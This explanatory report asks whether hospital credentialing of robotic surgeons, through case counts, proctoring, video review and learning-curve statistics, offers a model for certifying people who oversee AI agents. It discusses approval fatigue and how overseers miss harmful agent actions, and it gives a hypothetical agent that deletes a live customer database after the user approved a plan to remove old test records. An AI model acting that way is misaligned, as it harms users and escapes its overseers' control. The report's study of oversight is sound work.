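# Certifying that human overseers are competent to supervise advanced AI

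## Background: surgical robots, AI agents and human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Companies that use agents often assign a person, called an overseer, to monitor the system, approve or refuse its actions, or stop it. Assigning someone to this job does not show that they can do it well. Certification would be one way to find out. An institution would check an overseer's competence before they start the job, and perhaps again later.

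Hospitals already vet surgeons who want to use a surgical robot, through credentialing and privileging. Credentialing is an institution's check of a person's education, licence, training and experience. Privileging is the institution's permission for a credentialed person to perform specific procedures. A hospital might accept a surgeon's credentials and let her remove gallbladders with the robot, but not yet sections of bowel. The literature does not always keep the two terms distinct. *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery* (Harris, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately but also uses "credentialing" for a process that includes the authorisation.

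Whether AI oversight can borrow the arrangement depends a good deal on how closely operating with a surgical robot resembles overseeing an AI agent, and the two are less alike than the word "robot" suggests.

### The surgeon at the console

The robots now used in general surgery (operations on the bowel, gallbladder, hernias and so on) are telemanipulators, machines that carry an operator's movements to instruments at a distance. The surgeon sits at a console, sees inside the patient in three dimensions through a camera, and works the controls. A cart beside the patient has three or four hinged arms that hold the camera and instruments and move as the surgeon directs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears these devices for sale, explains in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

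That description fits most of the market but not all of it. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 surgical robots in FDA records through 2023 and sorted them by how much each one does without the surgeon. Forty-two work under continuous surgeon control. Four can run preprogrammed actions within a task, three can generate a plan for the individual patient and carry out part of it, and none is more autonomous than that. One of those three, an orthopaedic system called TSolution One, mills bone for knee and hip operations while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool, so during the milling the surgeon is much closer to an overseer.

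Research robots can be much more autonomous than those used in hospitals, where surgeons still control the operation. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins robot that completed a 17-step gallbladder removal on all eight gallbladders it attempted. The organs were outside a living body, so the robot did not have to handle bleeding or changes in a patient's condition.

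The surgeon controls the instruments directly, but the console is still not easy to use, because the surgeon loses much of the sense of touch and has to judge from the image how hard an instrument is pulling on tissue. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which touch feedback lowered the forces that surgeons applied and improved their accuracy. According to the same review, the da Vinci 5, the newest version of the dominant system, restores some of that sense by letting the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces.

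The surgeon also sits away from the patient, so a bedside assistant has to do the work at the table. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Is high-quality robotic surgery a solo performance by the console surgeon?*, report that in stomach cancer operations the assistant clears blood with suction so that the surgeon can see, clips vessels, staples and cuts tissue, and helps in emergencies. The assistant often works from a flat screen with instruments that lack the robot's wrist joints. Lu and colleagues, who are surgeons arguing from their own field, conclude that assistants need assessable standards too. If they are right, a certificate for the console surgeon covers only part of what keeps the patient safe.

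### What people do when they oversee an agent

A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps, such as which file to open, which command to run, and what to send to whom. The person exercises control at particular points, and what they can see differs from point to point. Coding agents are the clearest examples because developers already use them daily.

A person can oversee an AI agent by approving its actions one at a time. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. The developer then sees a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. For example, the developer might allow or refuse a command that deletes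 a folder.

A developer can also approve a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the developer accepts it. The developer can accept the plan and let the agent run, accept it but still check each edit, or send it back for changes.

Other overseers see the work only after it is finished. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the self-driving company Nuro that run overnight and return proposed code changes by morning for engineers to review.

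A fourth possibility is to watch for trouble during the run, though developers apparently seldom do this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Most of them rarely followed a run as it happened. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an abnormally long run, and one developer described stopping the agent, rewriting the instructions and starting over, because correcting it midway did not work. The developers put more effort into setting limits beforehand (one kept a list of things the agent must never delete) and reviewing the work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the interviewers' own company, and the interviews date from the summer of 2025, so the findings describe early heavy users rather than overseers in general.

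An overseer who is excellent in one of these positions may be unable to help in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, a user might approve a plan to "remove the old test records", and the agent might later issue a command that names the live customer database. Only somebody who saw that command could stop it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed nevertheless tended to treat a good plan as evidence that the agent had done what the plan described.

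*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that human approval of every command becomes impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which deployers would choose based on how risky and how reversible an action is. Product design has already moved in this direction. Claude Code's interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, where an automated reviewer (a classifier or AI model that judges an agent's action before it runs) handles most of the approval prompts in place of the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A certificate for overseers would therefore matter more for the decisions that organisations reserve for a person than for routine commands.

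### Having the evidence and missing it

An overseer may have all the necessary information on the screen and still approve a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it or to miss problems the machine did not flag. In the second case, a doctor might check only the regions that a scan-reading program has highlighted and overlook a bleed elsewhere in the image.

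Habituation has a different cause. People can start paying less attention to a repeated request because it has usually proved harmless, even if they don't particularly trust the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens to users who approve prompt after prompt so that the agent can continue. They add that an agent's user is usually also its overseer, and wants the task finished. Most of these users became overseers by using the software, not because anyone assigned them the role.

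Anthropic's usage figures are consistent with habituation but don't prove it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The same pattern would appear if nearly all single commands were harmless and plans often missed what the user wanted. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which approved actions were harmful, and controlled experiments on how well people detect dangerous commands have started to provide this information.

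### Why catching everything is not enough

Two numbers describe a reviewer's decisions. The detection rate is the share of harmful or mistaken items that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer stops. Neither means much alone, as an invented example shows. An agent proposes 100 actions, 10 harmful and 90 acceptable, and four reviewers go through them.

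| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Acceptable actions stopped (of 90) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Refuses everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Refuses half at random (average result) | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Reads and judges each action | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |

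A reviewer who refuses every action catches all the harmful ones, but the agent gets nothing done, and the company could get the same protection by switching it off. Counting correct decisions does not identify the careful reviewer either, because a reviewer who approves everything gets 90 out of 100 right, while the one who reads carefully gets 89. The careful reviewer stands out only when refusal rates for harmful and harmless actions are compared, having refused 80% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones. Every other reviewer in the table refuses both kinds at the same rate, as happens when decisions do not depend on whether an action is harmful.

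Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between the ability to tell good from bad and the general readiness to refuse. It measures ability as d′, which is z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The careful reader in the table has a d′ of about 2.1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study that puts language models in the overseer's role, gives the example of a reviewer with a 99% detection rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. Its d′ is also about 2.1, although it would look far better than the careful reader if judged only by its detection rate, and far worse if judged only by its false-alarm rate. On the usual assumptions, the two reviewers are equally good at telling harmful actions from acceptable ones, but the second is much readier to refuse and would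 block about 52 of the 90 acceptable actions.

Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm a missed action would do and how much disruption a blocked one would cause. The suspicious reviewer may be worth the disruption for an irreversible payment, but probably isn't for routine file edits.

### Performing a task and overseeing it

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish doing a task with an AI system from overseeing the system. In their hospital example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in a head scan and makes the diagnosis. The overseers are a senior radiologist, who audits such diagnoses, and safety officers, who watch for a decline in the tool's performance. They succeed by reducing harm from work done by other people or by the AI.

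The main difference between the surgical certificate and the proposed one is that a hospital certifies a surgeon to perform a task, while an overseer's certificate would have to show that the person notices when an AI system performs a task badly and then acts on it.

Skill at the task surely helps with noticing problems, but it may not be enough. Some of the experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found an agent's code slow to understand because they had not written it, and one spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations draw overseers both from subject-matter experts and from people trained in how AI systems fail. Robotic surgery offers no obvious guide to choosing between these groups, because the surgeon at the console is the one operating.

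Robotic surgery and AI oversight also leave different records. A surgical robot can log how the instruments moved, and bleeding or a complication may reveal that an operation was performed badly. When an overseer wrongly approves a harmful command, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct approval. If harmful commands are rare, an overseer can go months without seeing one, so a clean record over those months is weak evidence of competence.

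A surgeon who operates regularly practises the skill that the hospital checked, but overseeing AI agents may wear down the abilities that oversight needs. Mitchell and colleagues think it does. They revive an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator is when something goes wrong. Their position paper relies partly on studies of people using AI for other work, such as writing essays, so how quickly overseers of agents lose these abilities still needs to be measured.

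An overseer's effectiveness depends partly on things outside the person. *Design Considerations* takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Certification could perhaps provide some evidence of self-control, but it cannot supply the equipment an overseer needs, such as a working stop button or a screen that shows the command as well as the plan.

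Several questions need evidence. Do hospital checks make robotic surgery safer, and is the number of completed operations a useful measure of competence? How often do people stop an AI agent's harmful actions, with what false-alarm rate, and does training or practice improve either rate? Could a test predict how an overseer will behave during routine work, after hundreds of harmless requests? For some AI work, there may be no one available who can tell good work from bad, and it is unclear what a certificate would certify in those cases.

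## How a hospital clears a surgeon to use a robot

In the United States, each hospital decides which of its surgeons may operate with a robot. The federal rule for hospitals in Medicare, *42 CFR § 482.22* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), requires a hospital's doctors to examine every candidate's credentials and recommend whom to appoint. The governing body then makes the appointment. The hospital must also have written criteria for granting privileges. The rule does not specify a number of cases or mention robots, so the specific requirements come from local policy.

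### From application to independent operating

Suppose a surgeon has repaired hernias for ten years by laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with long hand-held instruments) but has never used a robot. If she applies to use one at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, she must meet Stony Brook Medicine's *Criteria for Privileges in Robotic Surgery*, last revised in 2019.

Stony Brook grants a surgeon robotic privileges only for operations she may already perform by conventional means, such as hernia repair. Her existing privilege is evidence that she knows the operation, and it means she can switch to laparoscopy if the robotic attempt goes badly. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* lists a stricter prerequisite of at least 20 open and laparoscopic operations in the past 12 months, with acceptable results.

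Next she takes a course on the machine. For surgeons already in practice, this usually means online modules and then two days with Intuitive, the manufacturer of the da Vinci robot, according to *The current state of surgeon credentialing in the robotic era* (Green, Levy and colleagues, 2020). She operates on a pig on the first day and on a human cadaver on the second, often practising the operation she plans to start with. Most US hospitals require the course, and she can show them a record of completing it. The record is weak evidence of her skill, and Intuitive (2023) states that its technology training does not convey certification, credentialing or privileges.

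A simulator can provide the first real measurement. The surgeon does virtual exercises at the console, and the software scores each one. Green and colleagues recommend that hospitals pick a few milestone exercises and set minimum scores based on how experts perform. Stony Brook lists no separate simulator score. Burke, Devine and colleagues report in *Robotic surgery governance structures* (2025) that the Royal College of Surgeons of England is more demanding and calls for at least nine hours of practice and scores above 90% on every measure. They searched worldwide for independent guidelines on running robotic programmes and found only three, all from the UK and Ireland.

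The surgeon must also watch three robotic operations in her specialty, preferably within three months. This confirms her attendance, and she presumably learns something about how the team works. Green and colleagues would rather have newcomers help at the bedside for at least five cases.

She then receives provisional privileges, which let her operate on patients only while a proctor watches. Stony Brook requires at least five proctored cases from a surgeon with no robotic background. The proctor rates her on a form, and she needs a score of 3, 4 or 5 in every category. After the fifth case, the proctor either recommends her for independent practice or asks for more cases. The proctor's recommendation goes to the hospital's director of robotic surgery, who then makes one to the department. The division chief, the department's credentials committee and the chief of service make the final decision.

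Another physician reviews at least the first five cases the surgeon performs alone. The chief of service picks the reviewer, and the director can order more proctoring at any point. The Joint Commission, a US accreditation body, requires some review of this kind in the hospitals it accredits. Its *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* explains that every new privilege triggers a period of focused review, with no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation. The hospital must define the method in advance and should consider qualitative evidence, such as colleagues' opinions, as well as figures such as infection rates.

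These reviews cover operations on real patients without a proctor in the room, but five cases is a small sample. A surgeon who causes a certain complication in one operation out of 20 has a 77% chance of not causing it in her first five cases. The reviewer therefore has to judge how she operated as well as how the patients did.

To keep her privileges, a surgeon needs ten robotic cases every two years as the primary surgeon, a log of those cases and a satisfactory quality review. She can appeal for an exception if she was on sick leave or sabbatical, but not because she couldn't get enough operating-room time.

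Hospitals find the continuing checks hard to keep up. The Joint Commission's (2026) list of the medical-staff standards that hospitals most often failed in 2025 includes three parts of ongoing evaluation: having a process, collecting the data and using the data. The Joint Commission kept both focused and ongoing evaluation when it reorganised its standards for 2026, as its webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025) explains.

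### Two hospitals' numbers, and 42 others

Deaconess Hospital's *Credentialing Criteria for Robotic Assisted Surgery Privileges*, approved in 2018 and again in 2023, has the same general structure as the Stony Brook criteria but quite different numbers.

| Requirement | Stony Brook | Deaconess |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for a surgeon new to robots | Approved course; 3 observed cases | Online tutorial; all simulator modules, if a simulator is available; 4 hours of hands-on practice; 2 cases as bedside assistant |
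| Proctored cases for a surgeon new to robots | 5 | 3 |
| Surgeon who trained on robots in residency or fellowship | 3 proctored cases, if she did at least 30 cases and finished within 18 months | No proctored cases listed, if she did at least 20 cases in two years and her programme director vouches for her |
| Surgeon with robotic experience elsewhere | No proctored cases, if she did at least 10 cases in the past year | No proctored cases listed, if she did at least 20 cases in two years |
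| Review after independence | At least the first 5 cases | Ongoing review of outcomes, with no set number |
| Cases needed for renewal | 10 in two years | 20 in two years |
| If the surgeon does too few | Referral to a quality or executive committee | 1 proctored case; full restart if she did fewer than 3 |

Robotic privileges are harder to get at Stony Brook and harder to keep at Deaconess. Stony Brook also treats surgeons with the same number of cases differently. A surgeon already on its staff can renew with five robotic cases a year. A surgeon who arrives from another hospital with five cases a year and no recent robotic training counts as a beginner, and needs the course, three observed cases and five proctored ones. The hospital may have a good reason for this, since it has watched its own surgeon's results and knows little about the newcomer's. If so, it is distinguishing the two surgeons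 by their results, because their case numbers are the same.

At Deaconess, a surgeon with 12 cases in two years must perform one satisfactorily in front of a proctor before renewal, and a surgeon with two cases must requalify from the beginning. A colleague's letter vouching for the surgeon's skill cannot make up for the missing cases. Neither hospital explains in its policy how it chose its numbers.

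These two hospitals are fairly typical in relying on counts. In *Robotic Surgery*, the Institute for Surgical Excellence, a US charity, describes two conferences it held to develop common credentialing standards. One of the publications that followed reviewed policies from 42 US hospitals. The hospitals required an average of 3.24 proctored cases, ranging from 1 to 10. Thirty-four of the policies covered maintaining privileges, and these required an average of 7.19 cases a year, ranging from 1 to 15. Stony Brook's five a year is below that average and Deaconess's ten is above it.

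Only 11 of the 42 policies limited the gap between cases. Without such a limit, a surgeon at Stony Brook could do ten operations in January, none for the next 23 months, and still have enough cases to renew. Green and colleagues mention a recommended maximum gap of four months. The English college sets the limit at 90 days. A surgeon who exceeds it must pass simulator exercises again, unless they have done more than 50 cases in two years.

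Few of the 42 policies included objective performance assessments or monitoring of patient outcomes, and the reviewers concluded that the requirements were probably inadequate. However, they compared documents and did not measure surgeons' skill or patients' results. In practice, a hospital might supervise its surgeons more closely than its policy requires, or it might not follow the policy. Still, the average numbers of required cases look low compared with the dozens that learning-curve studies often report.

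### What a proctor does

Green and colleagues distinguish a proctor from a preceptor. A preceptor teaches, is responsible for the patient and can perform the whole operation. A proctor observes and evaluates without scrubbing in or sitting at the console. Separating the roles gives better evidence of the candidate's skill, because if the evaluator performs the difficult part of an operation, nobody finds out whether the candidate could have done it.

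In practice, proctors often do both jobs. For *Scaling robotic surgery*, Harji, Mohan and colleagues (2025) held a focus group with ten surgeons who proctor robotic bowel surgery in the UK and Ireland. Three only give advice, five give advice but will take the console if there is a problem, and two operate jointly with the surgeon to illustrate points. At Deaconess, a proctor from the hospital's own staff may also act as co-surgeon.

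Standards for who is qualified to proctor vary widely. Stony Brook requires a physician with independent robotic privileges at the hospital, or an approved outsider if it has nobody in the specialty. Burke and colleagues describe 50 procedures on the platform as a common but crude cut-off, while the English college asks for more than 100, plus a library of the proctor's own operating videos. Japan formally certifies its urology proctors. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* reports that they need board certification, at least 40 cases as primary surgeon, a publication or conference presentation, and an official seminar on proctoring.

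Most of these requirements concern how well the proctor operates. Few test whether the proctor can recognise when another surgeon is operating badly, which is the skill the hospital relies on and the closest to what an AI overseer needs. Harji and colleagues found that the proctors they studied needed no teaching qualification and faced no periodic review or revalidation. Half had taken a course on training others to use robots, and three had taken no trainers' course.

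Proctors do not always have to be in the room. Four of the ten had proctored remotely, but they thought remote proctoring suited surgeons with some experience on the robot and did not suit first or complex cases. One of the guidelines Burke and colleagues reviewed calls for the proctor to be on site for at least the initial cases.

#### Stepping in

A proctor who sees an operation going wrong may not be able to do much about it. The leading case predates surgical robots. In 1980 an orthopaedic surgeon, Kenneth Hoek, watched two operations on Frances Clarke as an unpaid proctor for two hospitals. Clarke alleged that the operating surgeons had injured her through negligence, and she sued Hoek for failing to intervene. The California Court of Appeal held in *Clarke v. Hoek* (1985) that he had no duty to intervene. His role was "simply to observe and report". He had no relationship with the patient,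 had not created the danger and had no authority over the surgeons. Stepping in from outside the sterile field could have infected her, and treating her without her consent might have made him liable.

The hospitals' chiefs of staff had also argued that liability would discourage proctors from volunteering. The court accepted that a hospital itself owes patients a duty to keep its staff competent. The proctoring system therefore gives a patient some protection, but she cannot count on the proctor to intervene during the operation.

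The legal position of a proctor who takes over the controls is less clear. *Training, credentialing, proctoring and medicolegal risks of robotic urological surgery* (2009) argues that an observer should be immune from malpractice claims, but finds the position of a proctor who intervenes undefined. Harji and colleagues describe much the same uncertainty in the UK 16 years later. Much of the reasoning in *Clarke* depended on Hoek being an unpaid observer, so it would presumably give less protection to a proctor who is paid by a manufacturer and operates for part of the case.

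Proctors do intervene, and some institutions want them to be able to. The English college requires a proctor who could take over the operation. *How effective and sustainable is proctoring in robotic surgery?* studies the work of a German proctor who could take over briefly in difficult situations. The health lawyer LeeAnne Mitchell (2023) advises that if a hospital instructs a proctor to intervene when necessary, the patient should know this beforehand and the written consent should include it.

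Proctors who won't touch the controls can still urge a struggling surgeon to abandon the robot and finish by laparoscopy or open surgery, which the surgeon already knows how to do. Several in the focus group by Harji and colleagues said they would do this, and one had come to this position partly for "self-preservation".

Manufacturers' staff in the operating room are in a similar legal position. Yeary (2026) describes a ruling that company representatives had no duty to intervene when a surgeon allegedly misplaced screws, because their inaction did not increase the risk the surgeon had created.

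#### Who pays the proctor

Green and colleagues note that hospitals often bring in proctors from elsewhere, so that the evaluator doesn't know the surgeon. This deals with one source of bias, but the outsider may come from the manufacturer. Deaconess explicitly allows this. In the UK and Ireland, the manufacturers choose and pay the proctors. Proctors there told Harji and colleagues that they sometimes felt pressure to showcase instruments they did not normally use. They also said they had no say in which surgeons they trained, and that some of those surgeons seemed unsuitable.

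The proctors were also expected to sign surgeons off after only one to five cases. One proctor, who had seen a surgeon do only a few cases, all of different procedures, found it hard to write the email confirming that the surgeon was ready. Other proctors were willing to judge how a surgeon handled the robot but not the quality of the surgery, and wanted a professional body to share the decision.

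Burke and colleagues suggest that hospitals use their own experienced surgeons as proctors once they have enough of them. Another partial remedy, in the English guideline, is to have the surgeon, proctor, scrub nurse and anaesthetist all sign off each proctored case. The guideline still requires the proctor to be on the manufacturer's approved list.

### Judging the operation instead of counting it

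Some experts want hospitals to examine how surgeons operate rather than rely on how often they operate. For *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing* (2022), Stefanidis, Huffman and colleagues invited 28 US specialists to a conference, where the group drew up 91 possible credentialing criteria. The specialists then voted in three rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questionnaire repeatedly until the organisers can see where they agree. Seventy-six criteria reached the required 80% agreement: 49 in the first round, 19 in the second and 8 in the third.

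The experts agreed that hospitals should grant privileges based on video review and clearly defined performance benchmarks. In a video review, an experienced surgeon assesses a recording of the candidate operating. A benchmark is a standard set in advance, such as a minimum score on a simulator exercise. Unlike a simple case count, either method can give different results for two surgeons who have each done five cases.

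Video also has some advantages over a proctor in the room. Several people can score the same recording, and they need not know whose operation it is or have any connection with the manufacturer. But somebody qualified has to spend time watching, whereas an administrator can check a case log in minutes, which may be why case counts have lasted so long. Green and colleagues report that some institutions have nevertheless already replaced their case minimums with video or other internal reviews.

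The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) still includes annual case volume among its criteria for keeping privileges, along with complications, readmissions and returns to the operating room. It also states that there are no data linking credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes.

A Delphi survey measures agreement, so it shows that these specialists believe in the 76 criteria they accepted but not whether the criteria work. Their field also has close commercial ties. Martin Martino, one of the paper's authors, had disclosed in the earlier paper with Green that he consulted for Intuitive and other device companies. Two device companies, CMR Surgical and Johnson & Johnson, sponsored the Institute for Surgical Excellence's follow-up meeting in 2022. But these ties didn't obviously make the recommendations lenient,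 since the panel asked for considerably more than most hospitals did.

### Manufacturers, courts and insurers

A manufacturer's minimum training requirement can become a hospital's standard for independent practice, as happened at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. The facts below come from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017).

Intuitive required two proctored operations as part of its training, and Harrison gave surgeons privileges after those two. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three and the other four. Scott Bildsten, a urologist at Harrison, had performed 80 to 100 open prostate removals. In September 2008, after two proctored robotic operations, he performed his first unproctored one on Fred Taylor.

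Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, but Taylor had a body mass index of 39, when the company recommended patients below 30. He had also had three earlier operations on his lower abdomen, and Intuitive warned against operating on such patients. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not follow the company's instruction to tilt him steeply head-down. During the operation Taylor's rectal wall tore, and Bildsten converted to open surgery so that a colleague could repair it. Taylor then had respiratory and kidney failure, lost continence and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

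Taylor's side settled with the surgeons, their practice and the hospital, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. A jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The vote was 6–3, according to the Associated Press (2017). The majority reasoned that a hospital needs to know a device's dangers to design its credentialing process. They compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

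Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, criticized the ruling as an unwarranted expansion of the state's product-liability law. Intuitive had relied on the traditional rule that a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor.

The hospital remained responsible for the credentialing decision, a duty that Intuitive's own lawyer had said it could not delegate. The court did not rule that two proctored cases were too few, or that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons, which Taylor's side no longer claimed. The case arguably shows a problem with the scope of privileges as well as the number of cases. Harrison had cleared Bildsten for robotic prostate removal, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the hospital limited him to straightforward patients at first. The Stony Brook and Deaconess policies contain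 no such limit.

Lawsuits also affect hospitals through their insurers. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that US malpractice claims involving robotic surgery rose by more than 250% from 2006–2013 to 2014–2021. The total was only 61 cases, robotic surgery was growing quickly, and the defence won 77.8% of verdicts in the later period. Still, the average payout was about $1.25 million, and some patients complained that they had not understood how inexperienced their surgeon was with the robot.

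Johns Hopkins adopted a credentialing policy for robotic surgery after its malpractice insurer said it would otherwise stop covering robotic cases. *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery* (Fox, 2025) reports the account that Alisa Coker, who helped build the hospital's robotic credentialing programme, gave at a surgical congress. The hospital's surgeons had tried to introduce a policy a few years earlier, but its leaders rejected the first draft because they wanted to avoid new bureaucracy and leave the decisions to individual departments. Surgeons went on using the robots without a policy. By the time the insurer acted, lawyers for injured patients had begun to ask about surgeons' training and privileges.

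Coker concluded that surgeons should write these rules before someone without clinical expertise does it for them. But by her account, the carrier had asked for a policy "of any type", so its threat ensured that Hopkins would have rules but not that they would be good.

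## Learning curves and the number of cases required

A learning curve is the change in a performance measure as a person completes more cases. For surgeons, the measure is usually operating time, which tends to fall over the first operations and then level off. A hospital could require as many cases as it takes to reach that point, but researchers locate the point in different ways, and the choice of method can change the number of cases required by a lot.

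In *Learning curves in robotic and laparoscopic colorectal surgery*, Nocera, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 studies of bowel surgery containing 167 learning-curve analyses. In a third of the analyses, the original researchers had divided the cases into learning phases arbitrarily. About two thirds used CUSUM (cumulative sum), a running total of the differences between each case's result and a reference value.

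### How CUSUM produces a threshold

For operating times, the formula is

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + (xᵢ − r), starting from S₀ = 0

where xᵢ is the time of case i, r is the reference value and Sᵢ is the running total. The total rises when an operation takes longer than the reference and falls when it takes less. Researchers plot the total and usually treat its peak as the end of the learning phase.

The result depends on r, which researchers commonly set to the average of the operations they are analysing. This causes a problem in the following hypothetical example. A surgeon's first five operations take 200, 190, 170, 160 and 150 minutes, and her next five take 140 minutes each. The table gives her CUSUM calculated after five operations and again after ten.

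| Case | Time (minutes) | CUSUM calculated after 5 cases (average 174) | CUSUM calculated after 10 cases (average 157) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 26 | 43 |
| 2 | 190 | **42** | 76 |
| 3 | 170 | 38 | 89 |
| 4 | 160 | 24 | **92** |
| 5 | 150 | 0 | 85 |
| 6 | 140 | – | 68 |
| 7 | 140 | – | 51 |
| 8 | 140 | – | 34 |
| 9 | 140 | – | 17 |
| 10 | 140 | – | 0 |

After five operations, the peak is at case 2. After ten, it is at case 4, although the first five results are the same. The later operations lowered her average from 174 minutes to 157, so cases 3 and 4, which used to be faster than average, are now slower. When times fall steadily, the peak is the last case that took longer than the average, and the average depends on when the analyst stopped collecting data.

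This kind of CUSUM also doesn't show whether a surgeon is good or bad. If the invented surgeon had taken an hour longer over every operation, her average would have risen by an hour too, and the curve would have been identical. *A novel training program*, a study of robotic and laparoscopic rectal surgery, also uses CUSUM for a more serious outcome, surgical failure. The reference is each surgeon's own failure rate, so a surgeon who fails often has an easier standard to meet.

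Woodall, Rakovich and Steiner (2021) conclude in *An overview and critique of the use of cumulative sum methods* that researchers frequently misinterpret this version and that it is unhelpful for studying learning curves. They think fitting a curve to the results is better for most of its purposes.

Researchers still use the average operating time of a series as the reference for its learning curve. Bakr, Azhari and colleagues (2026), in *How Does a Robotic Lung Resection Programme Evolve?*, studied a British hospital's first 206 lung operations with the Versius robot, which took an average of 224 minutes. The learning curve peaked at case 49 for the whole programme, and at cases 19 and 28 for the two surgeons who had done enough operations to analyse separately. Replacing the average with the median or a trimmed average didn't move the programme's peak. But all of these references came from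 the same operations, so this check couldn't show whether a longer or shorter series would have moved it.

### Testing against an outside standard

Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, developed a version of the CUSUM test for learners, called LC-CUSUM. An ordinary CUSUM test assumes that performance is acceptable and signals when there is evidence that it isn't, whereas LC-CUSUM assumes that the learner is inadequate and signals when the results are good enough to reject that assumption. This seems right for credentialing, where candidates should have to show that they are ready.

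Petrillo, Ardiri and colleagues (2026), in *Platform-specific learning curve and early tibial radiographic agreement*, applied the test to one surgeon's first 30 partial knee replacements with a robot called ROSA. Without a robot, his usual time for this operation was 20 minutes. The researchers allowed five more minutes for the robot, so they defined an average of 25 minutes as adequate and 30 as inadequate. Each operation then changed his score as follows:

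wᵢ = [(30 − 25) / 4²] × (27.5 − xᵢ)

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ)

The 4 is the standard deviation of his earlier times, and 27.5 is halfway between the adequate and inadequate times. An operation that takes 25 minutes adds 0.78 points, and one that takes 30 minutes subtracts 0.78.

The second line keeps the score from falling below zero, so a learner can pass as soon as she has accumulated enough good results, even after a poor start. Without this floor, a learner whose first ten operations were slow would begin the eleventh with a score far below zero and might need many good results just to get back to where she started.

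An inadequate surgeon can also have a lucky run, so the researchers set a boundary that such a surgeon would rarely reach. They simulated two million series of 30 operations by a surgeon who averaged 30 minutes, and chose 4.5895, which about 5% of those series crossed. The real surgeon's score was 4.1979 after five operations and 6.0990 after six, so he passed on the sixth. His later operations could not change those scores, because the standard came from outside his own series.

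The surgeon may well have been fast enough with the robot from the start, with the test needing six operations to confirm it. A surgeon who took exactly 25 minutes every time would also pass at case 6, because five gains of 0.78 come to about 3.9, which is below the boundary, and six come to about 4.7, which is above it. The actual surgeon averaged 24.8 minutes over his first five operations and 23.1 over the other 25, and the difference was not statistically significant.

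Passing this test is evidence only of one expert's speed. The surgeon had done about 500 partial knee replacements by hand, was doing about 250 knee operations a year, and already used ROSA for total knee replacements. The researchers recorded no complications, and X-rays showed the shin-bone part of the implant within two degrees of the planned angles in all 30 patients. But they did not measure the position of the thigh-bone part, and only the first ten patients had reached their three-month check-up. Good results in all 30 patients are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Petrillo and colleagues warn that a different benchmark could have changed the result and that hospitals should not use case 6 as a credentialing threshold.

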